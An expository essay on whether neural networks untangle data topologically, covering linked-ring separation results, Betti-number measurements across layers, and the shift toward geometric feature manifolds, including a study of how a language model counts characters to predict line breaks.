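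Two curves with a linking number of zero cannot always be separated. In the Whitehead link, one curve passes through the other twice in opposite directions, so the crossings cancel, yet no isotopy separates the curves. Ren and Lim's theorem does not apply to this link, but combining Olah's theorem with Johnson's device of tilting the flat half of ReLU shows that a width-three ReLU network cannot separate the curves. If it could, a very slightly altered network with invertible layers would separate them too, and Olah's theorem would then imply that a separating isotopy exists, which is false.

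### How a network can fold

An activation function that changes direction escapes the argument. On the way from x to |x|, a point at −3 moves to 3 and passes straight through a point that stays at 1. The absolute value folds the line at zero, and a few such folds take the linked rings apart without any extra dimension:

| Step | First ring | Second ring |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (cos t, sin t, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) |
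| Fold the second coordinate | (cos t, \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) |
| Replace the second coordinate y by 1 − y | (cos t, 1 − \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, −cos s, sin s) |
| Fold all three coordinates | (\|cos t\|, 1 − \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, \|cos s\|, \|sin s\|) |

This construction is Ren and Lim's. Because |sin| + |cos| is never less than 1, y + z − x is at most 0 on the first ring and at least 1 on the second, so the plane y + z − x = 1/2 separates the rings.

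A residual network can fold even with ReLU, because

|x| = x + 2ReLU(−x).

For x = −3 this gives −3 + 6 = 3, and for positive x the second term is zero. The activation function GELU, common in transformers (the networks behind today's language models), multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It dips slightly to a minimum near x = −0.75 before rising, so a layer can stretch and shift the data across the dip to get a softened fold. Transformers also use attention, which combines information from different parts of the input by taking averages whose weights depend on that input. Ren and Lim choose settings by hand to make attention's output V-shaped near zero.

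Plain networks with monotonic activations therefore need Olah's fourth dimension, as do continuous flows such as neural ODEs, but networks that can fold space do not.

### Training on linked rings

Ren and Lim sampled 3,000 points from each of two thickened rings and trained networks of width three, with 30 random starts per setting. These are some of their accuracies on held-out points:

| Layers | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
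|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 12 | 57.7% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 50.3% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 90.1% |

No ReLU run at any depth beat 92.8%, while the best GELU run reached 100% at depths 5 to 12. In a separate comparison, the best residual ReLU run reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8, and the averages ranged from 96.6% to 98.5%.

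The average GELU network still did worse than the best ReLU network, so training did not usually find the right folds even though GELU networks can fold. As with the disk and ring, the theorem rules out only perfect separation, so 92.8% is not a limit it imposes. Kim, Min and Park (2024), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, proved that ReLU networks with three inputs and one output need a width of only three to make the average error as small as desired. Weights that give accuracies above 92.8% and below 100% therefore exist, but training did not find them.

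Measurements inside the best networks fit the theory. With ReLU, the smallest distance between the two rings fell from 0.83 to zero by the second layer, so the classes intersected. With GELU, the linking number was zero after one layer, and the distance then grew from 0.11 to 1.41.

Results in higher dimensions were less clear-cut. For two linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network of width five scored 98.6%, because the tangled region holds only a small share of the points. With 50 copies of the linked pair, the best scores were 84.8% for GELU, 80.2% for plain ReLU and 80.9% for residual ReLU, which had lost nearly all its advantage over plain ReLU. Extra width also helped more slowly than the theory might suggest. On ten linked pairs in seven dimensions, ReLU networks averaged 87.9% at width seven and 86.7% at width eight, although eight units are enough in principle.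 The average passed 99% only at width 28.

### Looking for links in photographs

Olah doubted that linked curves would appear in real data, but thought higher-dimensional links were plausible. Ren and Lim looked for links in CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers. They projected the images onto the three directions in which the data vary most, connected nearby images of the same class in a graph, and computed linking numbers between loops from different classes.

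They repeated this 11 times with randomly altered copies of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were strongly linked, meaning that links appeared in more than 70% of the runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of runs, and frogs and ships in 18%. Ren and Lim then trained image classifiers in which no layer was wider than the input. On deer and dogs, the best network with a non-monotonic activation scored 90.8%, compared with 89.6% for the best network with a monotonic one. On frogs and ships, the gap was 0.1 points. Adding residual connections removed the difference on deer and dogs, as the theory predicts.

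Ren and Lim call this evidence suggestive and correlational, and say that it concerns the three-dimensional projection, not the full pixel space. Deer also look more like dogs than frogs look like ships, which could explain why the first pair is harder. One of their checks, which used random projections, gives more reason for caution. They found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, depending on the projection, and even frogs and ships were linked in 11 of 20 projections.

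The dimension count behind Olah's 2n + 2 suggests that links in pixel space are unlikely. The loops that Ren and Lim found are curves, and curves cannot link in more than three dimensions. For two classes to link in 3,072 dimensions, their dimensions would have to add up to at least 3,071, and the manifold hypothesis implies that image classes have far fewer dimensions than that. Links are more plausible where a network reduces its data to a few dimensions. Ren and Lim point out that even wide models do this in places, such as inside a single attention head.

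## From handwritten digits to language models

The essay's only experiment on real data used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and networks that classify these images well are too wide to draw. Olah used the experiment to question the last step of a network, which divides the classes with flat boundaries.

### Voting by neighbours

Olah trained several small convolutional networks, a standard type for images, until they misclassified 1% of the test images. He then replaced the final linear classifier with k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the most common class among the k training images whose representations are closest to its own. The error fell consistently, by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is 10 to 20 fewer mistakes out of about 100.

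In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah calls linear separability a "huge, and possibly unreasonable" demand. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs only enough training points of the right class close by. In Olah's disk and ring example, every point of the disk is more than 1/3 away from every point of the ring. If the training set has a point of the right class within 1/3 of each new point, the single nearest neighbour always gives the right answer, even without any layers. The same reasoning works for the linked rings, so the width limits do not apply to this kind of classifier.

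However, raw pixels are a poor basis for such a vote. In *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), posted six months after the essay, Olah gives the distance between two similar digits as 4.53 and between two very different ones as 12.0, less than three times as much. The network still has to produce a representation in which distance reflects similarity.

Olah tried to train a network for this. Each image in a small training batch received votes from the other images in the batch, weighted by 1/distance. If an image of a 4 has another 4 at distance 1 and a 9 at distance 2, the votes are 1 and 1/2, so the correct label gets two-thirds of the total. Training can raise that share by moving the points. The best networks trained this way had a test error of 4 to 5%, compared with 1% from ordinary training. Olah had put little effort into tuning them, and still preferred the approach because it required something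 more reasonable of the network.

Neither result shows that the digits are topologically tangled, because a nearest-neighbour classifier would also outperform a flat boundary if the best boundary were merely curved. Olah's proposal relied on distances, which a homeomorphism can change almost arbitrarily, so it already belonged more to geometry than to topology.

### Counting pieces, loops and cavities

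Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tried to measure what happens to the shape of data inside a trained network. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, they credit Olah's essay as their inspiration but say it stopped short of treating networks as maps that change topology.

The researchers used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A solid ball has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a solid ring (1, 1, 0) and a hollow sphere (1, 0, 1). Because a dataset consists of separate points, they first linked each point to its k nearest neighbours. They measured the distance between two points by the number of links on the shortest route. They then joined groups of points within a chosen distance of one another into filled triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and used a program to count the pieces and holes in the result.

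The researchers built three datasets with known shapes. The first had nine disks in the holes of a larger disk, the second had nine pairs of linked rings, and the third had nine sets of nested spheres. They chose k and the scale so that the counts were correct for the input, then kept both fixed through all the layers. For each of about forty combinations of dataset and architecture, they trained at least 30 networks, with 4 to 10 layers, until the error on new points was about 0.01%.

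Each class nearly always ended up as a single piece with no holes. The counts of pieces and holes fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest, especially with tanh. In networks with fewer layers, the counts fell mostly in the last few layers.

For real data, the researchers had to compute the counts at several scales because they did not know the true shape. They reduced the MNIST images to 50 dimensions and trained networks with ten layers, mostly ten units wide, to tell one digit from the other nine. These are the total Betti numbers for images of the digit 0 at the finest scale:

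| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The starting figure depends heavily on the scale. At the next scale up, the same images have a total of 6, and at the coarsest scale they have 1, the lowest possible. At the middle scale, the tanh total also goes up and down, from 6 to 1, up to 14 and then down to 4. So it would be wrong to conclude that handwritten zeros form a shape with 525 pieces and holes.

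### Squeezing without merging

The leaky-ReLU row has a more serious problem. A leaky-ReLU layer with ten inputs and ten outputs is a homeomorphism unless its matrix is singular, which trained matrices almost never are. The true Betti numbers therefore could not have changed between the first and eighth layers, but the measured total fell from 340 to 1.

For example, six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 form two separate pieces when each is linked to its two nearest neighbours. Stretching and squeezing the line can move the last three points to 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The two nearest neighbours of the point at 2 are then those at 1 and 3.5, so the two pieces become one, even though no points have merged and the line has not torn. Because the measure counts links instead of lengths, a uniform change of size does not affect it, but a change in relative distances can.

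Naitzat and colleagues attribute the change in topology under tanh to rounding, since tanh cannot change topology in exact arithmetic either. In ordinary double precision, a computer rounds tanh to exactly 1 for inputs above about 19. In the 16-bit format they discuss, this happens from about 3.5, so inputs of 4 and 5 would merge. This does not explain the leaky-ReLU result, because leaky ReLU never levels off.

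A strictly topological measure would record which different inputs a network sends to the same place, because a continuous map can change the topology of a closed, bounded set only by gluing points together. Linking numbers are also strictly topological, and Ren and Lim's GELU layer reduced one to zero, which no amount of squeezing could do. Trained networks can therefore change topology, but the falling Betti numbers do not show how much they change it.

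Networks with spare width don't need to change the data's topology to separate the classes, because they can lift one class into an extra dimension, which leaves every piece and hole intact. Naitzat and colleagues showed that ordinary training also gathers each class into a tight cluster, and does so sooner with ReLU. This finding held across thousands of networks, but it is largely about geometry rather than topology.

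### From topology to distances and directions

Olah's own follow-up posts moved in the same direction. *Visualizing MNIST* describes the manifold hypothesis as one popular theory among others. A rival idea, from topological data analysis, was that such data form blobs with tentacles sticking out, but Olah wrote that "no one really knows."

The post compares ways of reducing MNIST to two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis shows the data from the angle that spreads them out most. Multidimensional scaling preserves all the distances as closely as possible. A third method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point near its original neighbours. Olah describes this as preserving topology, though he uses the word loosely, since the neighbours are determined by the original distances. In a three-dimensional picture, the digits stick out in separate clumps around an entangled middle. Olah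 thought this showed why 95% accuracy on MNIST is easy and further progress is harder. One badly written 6 looked like a zero and sat among the zeros. Untangling can't separate classes that actually overlap like this.

Three months later, in *Visualizing Representations*, Olah wanted to compare the representations that different networks learn. Two networks may differ only because their units are in a different order or because one representation is a rotated copy of the other. Neither change affects the distances between points, so he compared networks by their tables of distances. "Distance seems fundamental, here," he wrote. Topology would ignore too much for this purpose, because if every layer is a homeomorphism, the tangled spirals at the input and the separated spirals at the end are topologically the same shape.

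The post also mentions that directions in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, seem to carry meaning. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". This idea became much more important in Olah's later work.

On 20 May 2025, users of the forum Hacker News discussed *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, and Olah joined in. He wrote that he had "tried really hard" to understand networks through topology, and listed the two follow-up posts as examples. He had found the perspective useful in places, but after a decade he hadn't "gotten that much traction out of it", and had found much more success with two other ideas.

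The first is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which features correspond to directions. If a network represents one feature by the direction W₁ and another by W₂, an input with strengths x₁ and x₂ of these features produces

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

The second idea is circuits, the networks of connections through which features activate or suppress one another. For instance, features for "little room left on the line" and "long word coming next" might together activate a feature for "start a new line". Researchers can test such an explanation by changing one feature and watching the others. A claim about the overall shape of the data is harder to test this way.

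### Does distance matter more than shape?

Several commenters objected to the word "topology" in the post's title. One argued that networks warp data so that we can compare things by similarity, which requires "geometry, with a metric". Another pointed out that size matters when telling a tabby cat from a tiger. Olah replied that distances in the input are unreliable, because a Coca-Cola can and a stop sign may be close in pixel space, and a network has to undo this accidental closeness.

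The reply is right about pixels, but it does not successfully defend topology, because a network discards the accidental distances in its input and builds more useful ones, which its final classifier depends on. Olah had made a related point a year earlier in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He suspected that networks may bend a curve in more complicated ways than its topology requires to put its points at the right distances from each other.

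Another commenter doubted the manifold hypothesis, calling it an approximation people use to think about data. The commenter offered no measurements, but the evidence for exact manifolds is also thin. Naitzat and colleagues say that even the Klein bottle in nine-pixel image patches took years to find and is still under some debate. They consider the shape of all cat images far beyond what anyone can work out for the foreseeable future.

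When a commenter suggested that manifolds conflict with linear representations, Olah answered that the two are not necessarily in tension. The 2024 note explains why by separating two claims that earlier writing had conflated: that each feature has a single direction, and that features behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and each feature's representation scales with its strength. A feature can meet both conditions even if its direction W(θ) changes with a continuous quantity θ, such as the time of day. Its strength x scales that direction to give xW(θ), and as θ varies, the directions trace a curve.

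These feature manifolds differ from the manifolds in the original essay. Olah's 2014 hypothesis concerned the set of all natural inputs, such as every photograph of a dog. A feature manifold is a much smaller object that researchers can measure, and it shows how a network represents one property of an input.

### How a language model knows when to break a line

Five months after his comment, Olah co-authored a study of such manifolds, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025). The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Unlike a person, who can see the edge of the page, the model receives only a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words), so it has to work out how many characters each line contains.

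One of their examples is the Gettysburg Address, broken into lines of at most 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34. The next word, "fathers", needs eight more characters, including the space before it, but only six are left, so the model has to start a new line. It does this in three steps.

The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads, the parts of the model that collect information from earlier tokens, each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens and their typical length of about four characters. In the first layer, each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the outputs follows a curve. The researchers averaged the model's internal state for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, and that six dimensions account for 95% of the variation.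 Ten features together cover the curve, each active over a different range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65.

Next the model compares the count with the line width, which it has inferred from earlier lines and represents on a similar curve. An attention head uses the dot product of two vectors to measure how well they match. Certain heads rotate one curve against the other so that a count matches best with a slightly larger width. A strong match then means the end of the line is near. Distinguishing 5 remaining characters from 17 takes several such heads with different offsets.

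Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it predicts next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not, as in the final step of Olah's 2014 account. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

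The researchers also tested the account by intervening. When they replaced the part of the internal state that held the count with the average for another count, the model's prediction of where to break the line changed. Erasing that part seriously harmed the model's predictions only where a line break came next. The researchers could also create an illusion by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose. In code listings, these characters can mark a place to start counting, and in prose they diverted the counting heads' attention and disrupted the prediction.

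Topology explains little of this. A twisted curve from 1 to 150 is topologically the same as a straight line segment, and the model could in principle have used a straight line. But 150 distinguishable points on a line would need an enormous range of sizes, and the dot product of two positions on a line is just their product, which does not show whether they are nearly equal. The model relies instead on geometry, using bends to keep the points apart in a small space and rotation to compare them.

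### Circles and other curves

Topology matters more for quantities that repeat. An article from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes work in which the days of the week lie on a circle inside language models. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. The closed loop is a topological property, while the spacing of the days around it is geometric. Vision models have similar loops. Gurnee and colleagues recount that Olah predicted ripples in how the image classifier Inception v1 represents the orientation of curves, and that another researcher, Gorton, then found them.

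Following a curve can also give better control over a network. In *The world inside neural networks*, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally, examined a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. The representations of the car's position formed a string. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved a representation along it, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly up and down the hill. The more common method adds a fixed vector, which moves the representation in a straight line and can take it off the curve. For instance, the point halfway between opposite points on a circle is the centre, which represents no position on the circle. The finding concerns geometry, since a straight string and a bent one have the same topology.

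*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a LessWrong post that reproduces another Goodfire study, describes a "geometric turn" in this research, which it regards as a generalization of the idea that features are directions. Single directions still capture part of a curve. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a tool that breaks representations into directions found one feature for cold weather at one end of a temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other end.

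Gurnee and colleagues say that such fragments give a true but needlessly complicated description, and that finding the whole curve simplified their account of line-breaking. But they needed the fragments to find the curve. Their first attempt, without features, made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. Character counts are also unusually easy to study, since a program can compute the right value for every token. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing the next word, they used only individual features. They also had no automatic way to find curves for quantities nobody had thought to measure.
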